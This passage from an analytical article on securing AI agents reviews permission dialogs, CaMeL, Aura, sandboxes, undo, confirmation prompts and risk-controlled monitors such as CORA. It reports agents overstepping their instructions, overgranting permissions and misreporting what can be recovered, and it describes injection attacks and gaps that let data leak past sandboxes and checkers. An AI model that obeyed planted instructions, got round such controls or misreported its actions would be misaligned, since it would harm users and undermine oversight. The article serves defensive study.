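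A one-sentence reminder to check whether the task required the permission cut Gemini's unnecessary grants to 22.7 per cent and kept 94 per cent of the needed ones. It worked less well for GPT-5, halving the needed grants. In a smaller trial with calendar tasks, each model acted only as a permission checker. The models allowed none of the 32 irrelevant requests, but only four of the 32 needed ones.

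The study is limited to one research framework and artificial dialogs, and stronger models have since appeared. The agents also had no action for asking the user a question, so they could refuse a request but not easily refer it to the user. GPT-5's low score on needed requests partly reflects a disputed item, in which Contacts asked for access to the phone while the agent was only looking somebody up. Even so, the most careful model tested granted a quarter of unnecessary requests, which is a lot because each grant can outlast the task.

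There is a case for letting agents answer permission dialogs. People delegate a task to avoid dealing with its details, and someone who sees dialogs all day learns to tap "Allow" without reading. An agent that refuses every request may leave the user with an alarm that doesn't sound. However, a permission dialog is meant to get the user's decision, and an agent rewarded for finishing tasks is a poor substitute for the user. The agent may also be answering a fake dialog, since *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) points out that Android gives third-party agents no trusted sign that distinguishes a real system dialog from one that a malicious app has drawn over the screen.

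Wrongly granting a permission can release data that nobody can take back, while wrongly refusing one usually makes a task fail, and the user can repeat it. It would therefore be reasonable to let an agent tap "Don't allow" but reserve "Allow" for the user. Computer Control goes further by keeping agents out of Android's permission controller altogether, but that block does not cover agents that use other channels. *"Allow" to Achieve* proposes, but does not test, a separate layer that would approve a few well-tested, low-risk requests and send the rest to the user.

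### Rules that end with the task

Cai and colleagues call their approach task-centric access control. Their prototype, AgentSentry, sits between the agent and an emulated Android phone and works in four steps:

1. It turns the user's command into a structured description of the task.
2. It uses prepared templates to write a small set of rules for that task. Each rule names an agent, a resource, an operation and a context, for instance "this agent may read email from app-x.com during this registration".
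3. It intercepts every action and blocks it unless a rule allows it.
4. It deletes the rules when the task ends.

Cai and colleagues demonstrated AgentSentry on a registration task. The attacker's email contained the real code, 123456, followed by an instruction to send all the user's emails to an outside address. Without AgentSentry, the agent obeyed. With it, the agent tried to send the emails, found no rule that allowed sending, and went on to complete the registration. The injected text could not widen the rules because AgentSentry had derived them from the user's command.

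This is a single demonstration, so it does not show how many ordinary tasks such rules would break. It is also an easy case, because registering for an app never requires sending email. To handle the lease, AgentSentry would have to allow sending and then check the recipient and the attachment. With screen automation, it would first have to recognise that a tap at certain coordinates means "send", and Cai and colleagues do not explain how.

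Zou and colleagues avoid the problem with Aura, a design for a phone operating system in which agents don't operate apps through the screen. Each app supplies its own agent with structured functions. A central agent interprets the user's request and makes a plan but cannot operate apps itself. Every message between the central agent and the app agents passes through a protected part of the system called the Agent Kernel.

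The kernel's permission check resembles the three-way overlap. Each agent has a signed identity card that sets the maximum permissions it may ever request, *S*max. A model derives the permissions each step requires, *P*req. The kernel rejects the request unless *P*req ⊆ *S*max, meaning that every requested permission is within the maximum. For example, it rejects a calculator's request for contacts without asking the user. If the request passes but the agent does not yet hold the permission, the kernel asks the user.

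Aura applies further checks to sensitive operations, such as payments, reading contacts and sending data over the network. The kernel marks all data from web pages and other apps as tainted, along with anything derived from it. Tainted data can enter a sensitive operation only after the user approves. If the lease contained a new address for the landlord, Aura should stop and show it to the user. A model also compares the operation with the user's original request. An app's agent can contact only the internet domains listed on its card.

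Zou and colleagues compared Aura with two versions of Doubao on 35 ordinary tasks and 45 risky ones. Aura completed 33 of the ordinary tasks, while the Doubao versions completed 26 and 27. Aura took about 69 seconds on average, while Doubao took more than seven minutes. On the risky tasks, Aura carried out the harmful action twice, while the Doubao versions did so 19 and 18 times.

These figures don't show that security leaves performance intact, even though Aura did better than Doubao on both. Aura ran on a simulated phone with mock versions of the apps' functions, while Doubao had to navigate real screens, and the two used different models. Both versions of Doubao resisted all ten prompt injections in the test, so Aura's security advantage came from the other 35 risky tasks, which tested matters such as ethics, offensive content and private information. Comparing Aura with and without its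 kernel would be a fairer way to measure how security affects performance. The closest evidence is one of the two ordinary tasks that Aura failed, where the checking model wrongly classified a harmless action as dangerous.

Another case shows how much Aura depends on that checking model. A user asked the agent to forward a memo that contained a passcode and a note not to include the passcode in the message. Doubao sent the passcode, and Aura blocked the message. Blocking it was correct, but Aura did so by treating a sentence in a document as binding, which is what an injection attack relies on. This is fairly safe as long as such sentences can only restrict what the agent does, though an attacker could still use them to make tasks fail.

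### Following the data

CaMeL, a defence from Google DeepMind, is built around tracking where data comes from. One model, the planner, receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads emails, files or web pages. A second, quarantined model reads them and returns values to the program, such as a date or a name, but cannot use any tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its inputs and their labels. It then allows or denies the call and gives a reason, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes.

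To send the lease, the planner would write a program that gets the landlord's address from Contacts, finds the signed file and sends it. The hidden line about bank statements would reach only the quarantined model, which cannot add a step to the program. If the program had to take the address from an old email, the address would be labeled as coming from that email, and a policy could refuse to send a private file to it. An ordinary sandbox would not stop the file from being sent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that once a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can send private data in an email that looks plausible.

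*SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use typed tools to do office-like tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own competing defence, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 but let a few attacks through. CaMeL had to be adapted to the paper's set-up, which may have reduced the number of tasks it completed.

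In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed. Their own agent, which always tracks and restricts data, completed about as many as CaMeL did without the checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. Much of the loss may therefore come from the way CaMeL tracks and restricts data. Simpler limits can also lead to smaller losses. *Bounded Agents* restricts what agents can delegate to one another and reports a loss of 8.6 percentage points on AgentDojo.

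CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. It labels a variable only when the program changes it, so a program can leak a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a variable stays "true" only if the user's bank balance is high. Because nothing changed the variable, it has no label, and CaMeL lets through an email that depends on it. An attacker would need the planner to write such a program, which should be difficult when the planner never reads the attacker's text. According to *CaMeLoT*, CaMeL also checks each call against its policies separately, so a rule such as "one email per task" is hard to express. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) finds that the guarantee for a single agent does not carry over when several CaMeL agents work together, which matters for designs like Aura, where every app has its own agent.

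CaMeL's most serious limit on phones and desktops is that it was built for typed tools. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to agents that click. The planner has to write the entire plan before the agent observes the screen, with a branch for every situation it can foresee, such as a cookie banner or an already open browser. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo.

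The protected agent solved 28 per cent of 109 desktop tasks at the first attempt and 57 per cent within five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved all 109 without the defence. The 57 per cent figure is relevant only if something can pick out the successful attempt, and five attempts are not much use when the task is to send an email or place an order.

An attacker could not add new actions to these plans but could influence which branch the agent took. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner. The plan included a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. They left CaMeL's data policies out of the experiment because a click alone gives such policies little information to evaluate. Instead, they tried extra checks that compared the screenshot with the page's code or asked a second model, but these did not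 reliably stop the attacks.

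## Sandboxes and undo

Unlike CaMeL and the checks researchers added to it, a sandbox does not have to judge whether each action is safe, because its limits are the same whether the agent has made a mistake, followed a planted instruction or chosen to do harm. The agent can still do damage within those limits, and undo can reverse some of it.

### How a sandbox works

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to read a disk or use a network, and the kernel can block the request. Suppose an agent runs a script that tries to open a tax return and upload it to an unknown server. The kernel checks the file's location against the rules for that script and blocks access to anything outside the permitted folders. If the tax return is in a permitted folder, the system can still block the connection to the server. The script can't get around these rules by starting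 a second program, because that program inherits them. The system also has to stop the script from controlling programs outside the sandbox, for example by typing into an open terminal window, because those programs could open and upload the file for it.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which announced a sandbox for the coding agent Claude Code in October 2025, explains why a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. With file limits alone, an agent hijacked by prompt injection can send out any secret it can read, such as the SSH keys that log a developer in to other computers. With network limits alone, the agent could regain network access by rewriting a program or settings file that is later used outside the sandbox.

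The British government test in July 2026 is an example of the first weakness, because the agents did their harm through the open internet connection.

### The main forms of isolation

Android and iOS keep each app's files in private storage that other apps cannot open, so an assistant cannot read a banking app's files directly. It may not need to, because an agent that operates the banking app can have the app open those files and show them on the screen. A compromised assistant could reach its own stored data, the internet and anything the user has granted it, such as contacts. It could also do much of what a person could do in the apps it operates, even when those apps run on Android's virtual display.

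A desktop system can give the agent a separate user account, as it would for a second person sharing the computer. Each file's permissions determine which accounts may read or change it, and most files don't give the agent's account access. A compromised agent could still reach shared folders, programs available to all users and usually the internet. The separate account also lets the system record which actions were the agent's.

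An operating system can sandbox a single program by applying a list of rules to it and everything it starts, while the program still runs in the user's own account. Apple requires this kind of sandbox for apps in the Mac App Store. The sandbox starts quickly and uses few resources, which suits an agent that runs hundreds of short commands. A compromised agent could still use every file and server that the rules permit. The agent also shares a kernel with the user's other programs, so a kernel flaw might let it escape.

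A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system and kernel. An agent that takes over that operating system still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that divides the real hardware between virtual machines. Until then, the agent can reach only what is inside the machine, any folders the user has shared with it, and any network it is connected to. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) cites research on language models' growing ability to escape sandboxes as a reason for "micro-VMs", small virtual machines that the company plans to offer for higher-risk work. The strongest models of 2026 can find and exploit software flaws on their own, so a sandbox now has to withstand skilled attacks by the agent inside it.

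The agent can also run on a remote computer, where it can't reach the user's laptop. Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents documentation* describes cloud PCs that businesses can rent for their agents on demand. Microsoft resets the agents' sessions between uses, which should remove anything harmful that an agent has left on the machine. But an agent that handles a company's email has to sign in to the mail system, so a compromised one can send the wrong email as easily from a cloud PC as from a laptop, and resetting the cloud PC won't undo that.

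The last two forms best isolate the user's files from the agent, but a user who wants help with those files has to copy them into the sandbox or share them with it. If the user shares the whole Documents folder with a virtual machine, those documents have little protection.

### Agent accounts in Windows

Microsoft has built a separate account and a separate desktop, called an agent workspace, for agents that click and type in Windows apps. The first agent to use the workspace was Copilot Actions, which can organise files or send emails for the user. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the apps that Copilot Actions operates also run under the agent's account, so the system can distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

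Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows feature that gives each AI agent its own account and session. The agent can work there while the user does something else, and it has only a limited view of the user's desktop. Microsoft considers this more efficient for common tasks than a full virtual machine. The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on, which turns it on for everyone who uses the computer.

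Once it has access, the agent can read and change files in six folders inside the user's profile folder: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. It has little access to the rest of the profile folder, where Windows programs keep much of their private data. In the first preview, turning on the feature gave the agent access to all six folders. Later previews ask the user, who can choose "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent.

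As Microsoft describes it, that choice covers all six folders together. An agent that needs Pictures to sort holiday photos would also get Documents, which may hold the user's lease and bank statements. In its principles for agents, on the same page, Microsoft calls for privileges that are "granular, specific and time bound". Permanent access to all six folders meets none of these criteria, although Microsoft promises finer controls before general release. Agents can also use apps available to every account on the computer and open folders that all users share.

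Microsoft's page describes file and app access in some detail but no limit on network access. Yet Microsoft also warns there that text planted in a document or on the screen could cause an agent to leak data or install malware. The file rules would not prevent an agent that can read the Documents folder from leaking its contents.

When Microsoft last updated the page, in December 2025, the workspace was still a preview for Windows Insiders, who test early versions of Windows. Microsoft has since put much of its effort into a more general system, Microsoft Execution Containers, which it released for general use in October 2026. *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, published at the same time, still described Copilot's use of local context and ability to act for the user as future features.

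With Execution Containers, a developer or administrator lists the files and network destinations an agent needs, and Windows enforces the list. The agent has no control over the list and cannot add to it. Microsoft wrote in its October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, that "an agent cannot be its own security authority." In Microsoft's example, a coding agent updating a website can change the site's files and read the settings of the server that hosts it, but cannot change those settings, even if it decides that doing so would be the quickest way to finish.

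The strength of the boundary depends on the type of container. In June, Microsoft announced process isolation for coding agents, which need fast responses, and session isolation for longer jobs. Session isolation gives the agent its own account and blocks its access to the user's screen, clipboard and keyboard. Microsoft planned to support only non-interactive sessions at first, which presumably excludes agents that need to click on a desktop.

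Developers also choose how much of an agent to contain. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes one arrangement in which the agent stays in the user's session and only its tool calls and generated code run in containers. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot uses process isolation for the code it generates. An agent whose developer uses no containment would run with the user's ordinary access unless an employer imposed restrictions. Some of the tools for doing so were not yet available in October, when *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that policies for managing these containers through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, were due "soon".

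### The sandbox in Claude Code

Claude Code writes programs, tests them and runs commands on a developer's own computer. Without a sandbox, it asks before most commands and changes. With the sandbox on, it can run commands without asking, because the operating system limits what they can do. Anthropic uses a sandboxing system built into macOS, called Seatbelt, and a similar tool on Linux, called bubblewrap. Anthropic sets these default limits in its documentation:

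| A command tries to | Default result |
|---|---|
| Change a file in the project folder | Allowed |
| Change a file elsewhere in the user's home folder | Refused |
| Change Claude Code's settings or a terminal startup file in the project folder | Refused |
| Read a file elsewhere on the computer, including most files that hold passwords or keys | Allowed |
| Connect to a server on the approved list | Allowed |
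| Connect to any other server | The command waits for a decision, usually the user's |

The third rule stops a command from writing an instruction into a file that the developer's terminal or Claude Code later loads outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access. It applies even when another rule lets Claude edit the whole folder.

More surprisingly, a sandboxed command can read almost everything on the computer by default. Developers can block particular files, but Anthropic doesn't supply a list of files that hold credentials, so the network rules are the main default protection against secrets leaving the computer. A sandboxed command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each server's name against a list of approved servers, which starts empty.

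By default, the proxy doesn't look inside encrypted traffic. If the developer has approved GitHub so that Claude can fetch code, a malicious command might upload the developer's keys to an attacker's GitHub account, and the proxy would allow it because the server's name is approved. One of Anthropic's remedies is to give the command a placeholder instead of the real key. The proxy swaps in the real key only when a request goes to a server the developer has chosen for that key. The cloud version of Claude Code keeps GitHub credentials outside the sandbox, and a proxy adds them only after checking that code is going to the right branch of the project.

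Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and is not available when Claude Code runs directly on Windows. It covers only the commands that Claude runs and the programs they start. Claude's tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the developer has set it to stop instead.

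If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may also retry it outside, because some legitimate tools don't work under the restrictions. The user has to approve the retry in manual mode, while a second model decides in automatic mode. If the developer has already written a rule that allows the command, the same rule allows the retry outside the sandbox without a prompt. A strict mode turns these retries off, and anyone relying on the sandbox as a security boundary should use it.

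In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 per cent. Anthropic argues that this also makes people safer, since those who constantly click "approve" stop paying attention to what they approve. That is plausible, and the remaining prompts should concern more serious matters. But the figure counts interruptions among Anthropic's own staff, and doesn't measure how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

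### Damage within the limits

No sandbox can prevent misuse of the access that a task requires. Microsoft's coding agent cannot change the server's settings, but it can delete the website's home page, because updating the site means changing its files. An assistant that tidies a photo library must be able to delete photos. The kernel can check whether a file is in the permitted folder, but not whether a photo is a duplicate or irreplaceable.

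Narrower access helps a little. The agent could have permission to read every photo but delete only those in one album. Beyond that point, the system has to let the agent act and keep a way back. There are four common techniques:

- **Trash folders.** Deleting a file moves it to another folder, and its contents stay on the disk until somebody empties the trash or a time limit passes. This does not protect a file that the agent overwrites, and many deletion commands skip the trash.
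- **Snapshots.** The system records the state of a whole disk, or a large part of it, at one moment. The user can later return everything to that state or copy back single files.
- **Copy-on-write storage.** This makes snapshots cheap. The system stores files in small blocks, and a snapshot is at first only a record of which blocks were in use. When a program changes a block, the system writes the new version somewhere else and keeps the old one for the snapshot.
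- **Staged changes.** The agent works on a separate layer that looks like the real folder. The real files stay as they are until the user accepts the changes, and rejecting them means throwing the layer away.

With copy-on-write storage, a snapshot takes up roughly as much extra space as the data that programs have changed or deleted since it was taken. On a disk with 400 GB of files, a new snapshot takes up almost no space. If an agent then deletes 30 GB of photos, the snapshot keeps them, so the disk stays as full as before.

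### The wrong photos

Suppose a user asks a desktop agent to free up storage on a laptop and to tell the user's sister when their shared photo album is tidy. The agent finds two folders of different photos with the same file names, because the camera reached the end of its numbering and started again. The agent mistakes one folder for a copy of the other.

1. At 14:00, the system takes a snapshot before the agent starts.
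2. At 14:02, the agent moves 6,000 photos, 30 GB in all, to the trash.
3. At 14:03, the agent checks the free space. It has not changed, because the photos are still on the disk, so the agent empties the trash.
4. At 14:05, the program that syncs the laptop with a cloud photo service finds the photos gone and deletes them from the cloud. The user's phone then removes them too.
5. At 14:06, the agent writes to the sister that the album is tidy and she can delete her own copies.
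6. At 14:30, the user writes two pages of a letter, and at 15:00 looks for a photo and cannot find it.

Unlike many of the agents that Shao and colleagues studied, this one checked its progress, and the result led it to destroy the easiest means of undo. The snapshot is still there, but it restores only part of what the user has lost:

| | Does the 14:00 snapshot restore it? |
|---|---|
| Photos that the laptop held in full | Yes |
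| Photos that the laptop held only as small previews, with the originals in the cloud | Only the previews |
| Copies in the cloud and on the phone | No, though the cloud service may have its own trash |
| Captions, albums and sharing settings that only the cloud service held | No |
| The message to the sister, and any photos she has deleted | No |
| The letter | No, and returning the whole disk to 14:00 would erase it |

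The safest course is to pause syncing, copy only the photo folder out of the snapshot, and recover the rest from the cloud service's trash before its time limit passes. If syncing stays on, some services may upload the restored photos as new files, while others may treat the deletion as the latest change and remove them again.

The folders that Windows opens to agents are often synced. According to the technology site 3DTested, Windows can automatically back them up and sync them to a cloud service. A synced copy protects against a broken laptop, but it is a poor backup against an agent's mistake because the service copies the mistake too.

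The task also conflicts with undo, because the photos still take up space as long as the snapshot or the trash keeps them. An agent trying to free space therefore has a reason to delete the snapshot next, even if it isn't malicious and no attacker is involved. The agent must not be able to do that, which is another reason to give it an account without administrator rights. The system could then free the space after a week or two, once the user has had time to notice anything missing.

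The user should not have to rely on the agent's account of what is recoverable either, since Replit's agent was wrong about Lemkin's database.

Staging would have worked better for the photos. The agent would have marked the 6,000 files for deletion in its own layer, leaving the real folder intact, so the sync program would have had no deletions to sync. The message could have waited as a draft. The user would then have had to review the photos before accepting the deletions, and few people will examine 6,000 thumbnails carefully. A sample of 20 pairs, shown side by side, would probably have revealed this mistake.

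Staging gets harder when the user and the agent work on the same files. If the user crops a photo that the agent has marked for deletion, the system has to decide which change to keep. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent software, lists a version of this among the field's open problems. In that version, several agents share a program's files and need transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all.

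Undo also cannot reverse leaks. A snapshot can restore a document that an agent has deleted, but it cannot take back one that the agent has sent to someone, so the network limit has to stop private data from being sent in the first place.

### Showing the user the state of the sandbox

A user who trusts a sandbox needs to know that it is on and still working. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined the interfaces of 22 agent systems. Many made clear that the agent was working in a sandbox, but few showed what the researchers call the sandbox's health, such as its age and any signs that activity has leaked out.

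Feng and colleagues want regulators to require such a display and to prioritize it over features that developers already have good reason to build. Many developers show an agent's reasoning because users like it, but a health display adds little to a product's everyday appeal. A requirement would also lead developers to build the monitoring behind the display, which is probably more valuable than the display itself.

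It is hard to find a meaningful measure to show users. Age is easy to measure and somewhat useful, since a sandbox that has run for weeks may have accumulated files, passwords and approved servers. Signs of a leak are much harder to detect, and a capable agent may hide them. In the British test, staff noticed odd traffic only after agents had acted against outsiders. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a poor measure could convince users that a broken sandbox is healthy.

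Plain facts about the limits would be less prone to this problem. The display could list the folders the agent can change, the servers it can contact, and any command that has run outside the sandbox. Claude Code already has a panel that shows the current settings, and its prompt for a retry in manual mode labels the command "unsandboxed". A permanent indicator would help most when a component is missing and commands run without a sandbox.

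The display could also show what the user can still undo. Feng and colleagues ask whether a system should stop at once, finish the current step or roll back what the agent has just done when a user interrupts and takes over. If the user stopped the agent at 14:02, the photos would all still be in the trash, and the user could recover them in a minute. By 14:05, the user would need to know that the deletion had reached the cloud and how long the service would keep the files.

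## When the user must confirm an action

Restoring a snapshot cannot undo a payment or a sent message. For irreversible actions like these, platform owners rely mostly on confirmation, in which the agent pauses until the user approves the specific action. Confirmation protects users only if they read the request, notice what is wrong and refuse.

### What Gemini asks and shows

On Android, Gemini may present a plan before it starts a task, and the user can correct the plan by typing. According to Google's help page, Gemini asks for confirmation during the task before it sends a message, for example to a driver, or changes a delivery address. When the task requires a password, payment details, a new account or the final step of a purchase, Gemini hands over control and the user completes that step in the app.

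Handover is safer than confirmation because the user sees the shop's own checkout page and presses the shop's button, so Gemini cannot misdescribe the order or buy something other than what the user approved. Handover takes the user more effort, though, and Google lists unnecessary handovers among Gemini's possible errors. Both safeguards depend on Gemini recognising when they are needed, and Google writes only that Gemini "aims to" ask for confirmation.

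The user can also stop the task or take it over from the live view of the virtual display. According to Google's security principles, a notification that the user cannot dismiss stays at the top of the screen while that view is closed. The notification shows that Gemini is running, but not what it is doing.

Google calls monitoring the most important protection against risk during screen automation. But an agent that works in the background is useful largely because the user can do something else. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise existing agents on tasks such as booking travel. Six said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take over at any time.

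Google has promised a 24-hour activity history for the Privacy Dashboard, but it would help only after Gemini had acted. A user who noticed on Sunday that Gemini had ordered groceries on Friday would find no entry. Even on Friday, the history as Google describes it would list the grocery app, but not what Gemini had bought or whether anyone had approved it.

### When asking pays

A confirmation is worth showing when the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than the cost of the interruption:

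*a* · *p* · *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the action is wrong, *L* is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, *a* is the share of wrong actions that the user catches when asked, and *c* is the loss from interrupting the user.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong, a wrong action costs $500 and an interruption costs 8 cents. Eight cents is the value of eight seconds to somebody whose time is worth $36 an hour. Eight seconds is also about how long people spent on each request in an experiment that Yan (2026) describes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

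Each prompt costs 8 cents. If the user catches every error, a prompt prevents 1 × 0.001 × $500, or 50 cents, of loss, so asking is worthwhile. If the user catches only one error in ten, it prevents 5 cents of loss, which is less than it costs. Asking breaks even when the user catches 16 per cent of errors.

Being able to undo an action reduces *L*, which changes whether the agent should ask the user to confirm it. If an agent moves photos to the trash by mistake, the user can restore them in a minute, so the agent should not ask first, but it should ask before emptying the trash.

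The formula leaves out the cost of refusing a correct action. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action refused about 6 per cent of the actions their task required. If each such refusal costs 50 cents, that adds roughly 3 cents to the cost of every prompt. The formula also treats each prompt separately, although an extra prompt may make the user less careful with the next one.

In a long task, a check partway through can save work as well as prevent harm. Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checks to minimise the expected time spent checking, finding and correcting errors, and redoing later steps. In a test with 48 people, 39 preferred these checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.5 per cent less time. But the model minimises only time. An irreversible action, such as sending an email, has to be checked beforehand, even when checking at another moment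 would be more efficient.

### How carefully people read prompts

Phone users were ignoring permission requests long before agents arrived. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 in a laboratory, when Android still listed an app's permissions at installation. In both studies, only 17 per cent paid attention to the list. In the survey, 3 per cent correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

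Agents can ask for approval hundreds of times in a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31 cases, some of which overlap with those 80, the prompt did not show what the action would do to the user's files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

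Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, all for its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so the high acceptance rate alone does not prove that users are careless. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude proposes, but the comparison with prompts is loose because people may reject a plan when they prefer a different design.

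In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

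The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files would probably do better. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing these prompts. But low stakes alone would not explain why testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. Apple has also objected to relying on consent screens, in the dispute over Europe's order on Android.

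Yan's results are more encouraging. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who approved each action separately blocked 59.6 per cent of these seven actions. The prompts described every action in plain language and gave the data, recipient or amount involved, which may have helped. But the session took only about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were wrong, so participants had more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one error in 1,000 actions.

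They also caught some errors more often than others. Of the 34 people who reviewed each action, 30 allowed the assistant to phone the airport, which nobody had requested, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. They seem to have judged whether an action was harmless or helpful more than whether they had asked for it. The models in the permission-dialog study made a similar mistake.

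The table puts these catch rates into the formula, with the same one-in-1,000 error rate and 8-cent interruption.

| Who reviewed the prompt | Share caught | Loss prevented per prompt, if *L* = $500 | Smallest loss worth asking about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan's participants | 59.6% | 29.8 cents | $134 |
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 17% | 8.5 cents | $471 |
| Anthropic's testers, on average | 13.6% | 6.8 cents | $588 |
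| Anthropic's testers, after 50 prompts | 5% | 2.5 cents | $1,600 |

The last row somewhat overstates the case against asking, because a reflexive click takes less than eight seconds. But the agent still has to wait for the user to return to the screen. If it asks about every $20 purchase, the user may also pay too little attention when it asks about a $2,000 one.

Users could instead decide in advance. Yan had a second group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than the people who had to approve each action. Rules save attention only when they are set to "allow" or "never", but the group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. It then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions it was asked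 about. Having set rules may have made people trust whatever came through, but the experiment does not establish why.

### Letting a model check first

Anthropic addresses prompt fatigue with auto mode, in which a second model reviews risky actions in place of the user. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps. When the reviewing model blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

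The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because an agent can argue persuasively that the user has already agreed. It also removes the contents of pages and files, where an attacker could have planted instructions.

Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the tester experiment. In the earlier example, that would prevent 44.5 cents of loss per action without interrupting anybody. It did worse in an earlier test on real behaviour, where the reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. The reviewer usually recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent, for instance treating a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite its history. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still advises people to review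 high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

These results come from commands that a model can read as text, but a reviewer for phone agents would have to interpret taps and the screen around them.

### CORA and the harm budget

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, present a checking system for phone agents that work through the screen. Its user sets a budget for harm, say 1 per cent of steps, and the system works out how risky an action must look before it intervenes. The method is called conformal risk control:

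1. The agent proposes an action, such as a tap on "Confirm transfer". A model called the Guardian gives the action a risk score from 0 to 1, using the user's request, the screen, the recent steps and the action itself.
2. The system runs the action if its score is no higher than a threshold, *τ*. Otherwise it stops the action. A higher threshold means fewer interruptions but more risk.
3. To set the threshold, the researchers take *n* steps already labelled as harmful or safe, none of which they used to train the Guardian. For each possible threshold, they count the harmful steps that the system would have run. Call this number *K*(*τ*).
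4. They choose the highest threshold that satisfies (*K*(*τ*) + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*, where *α* is the budget.

With 999 labelled steps and a budget of 1 per cent, *K* can be at most nine, so the threshold rises until just before it would let a tenth harmful step through. The 1 added to the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the next step is harmful and the system runs it.

The method guarantees that the next step has, on average, at most a probability *α* of being both harmful and run automatically. This holds even if the Guardian is poor at recognising harm, because a poor Guardian leads to a lower threshold and more interruptions. But the guarantee assumes that the new step is exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that it comes from the same mix of situations and could have appeared anywhere among them.

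This guarantee is limited. It caps the harmful steps that run as a share of all the steps the agent proposes, including those the system stops. If the agent proposes 1,000 steps and the system runs only 100, ten of them harmful, it meets a 1 per cent budget even though a tenth of the steps it ran were harmful. The budget also applies to each step rather than to the whole task, so under a 5 per cent budget, a grocery order with 20 taps could average one harmful tap. A mistyped greeting counts as much as a transfer of the user's savings if both are labelled harmful.

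If one action in 1,000 is wrong, as in the earlier example, the system can run every action and still meet a 1 per cent budget. Stopping nine in ten of the wrong actions would require a budget of 0.01 per cent. The fraction in step 4 can never be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), so meeting that budget would require at least 9,999 labelled steps, even if no harmful step got through.

When the Guardian stops an action, a second model, the Diagnostician, recommends whether to abandon the task, ask the user or have the agent reconsider. Both models judge the action against the user's original request and treat text on the screen as evidence, never as an instruction. With this separation, the share of steps that were both harmful and carried out fell from 5.6 to 1.3 per cent in one test at a fixed threshold.

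Feng, Du and colleagues also built Phone-Harm, a benchmark of 150 harmful tasks and 150 ordinary ones. The harmful tasks include malicious requests, injected instructions and mistakes by the agent. On the harmful tasks, CORA ran 79.8 per cent of the steps, including harmful ones that made up 4.4 per cent of all steps. On the ordinary tasks, it called the Diagnostician for only 0.4 per cent of steps, which would be a tolerable number of interruptions.

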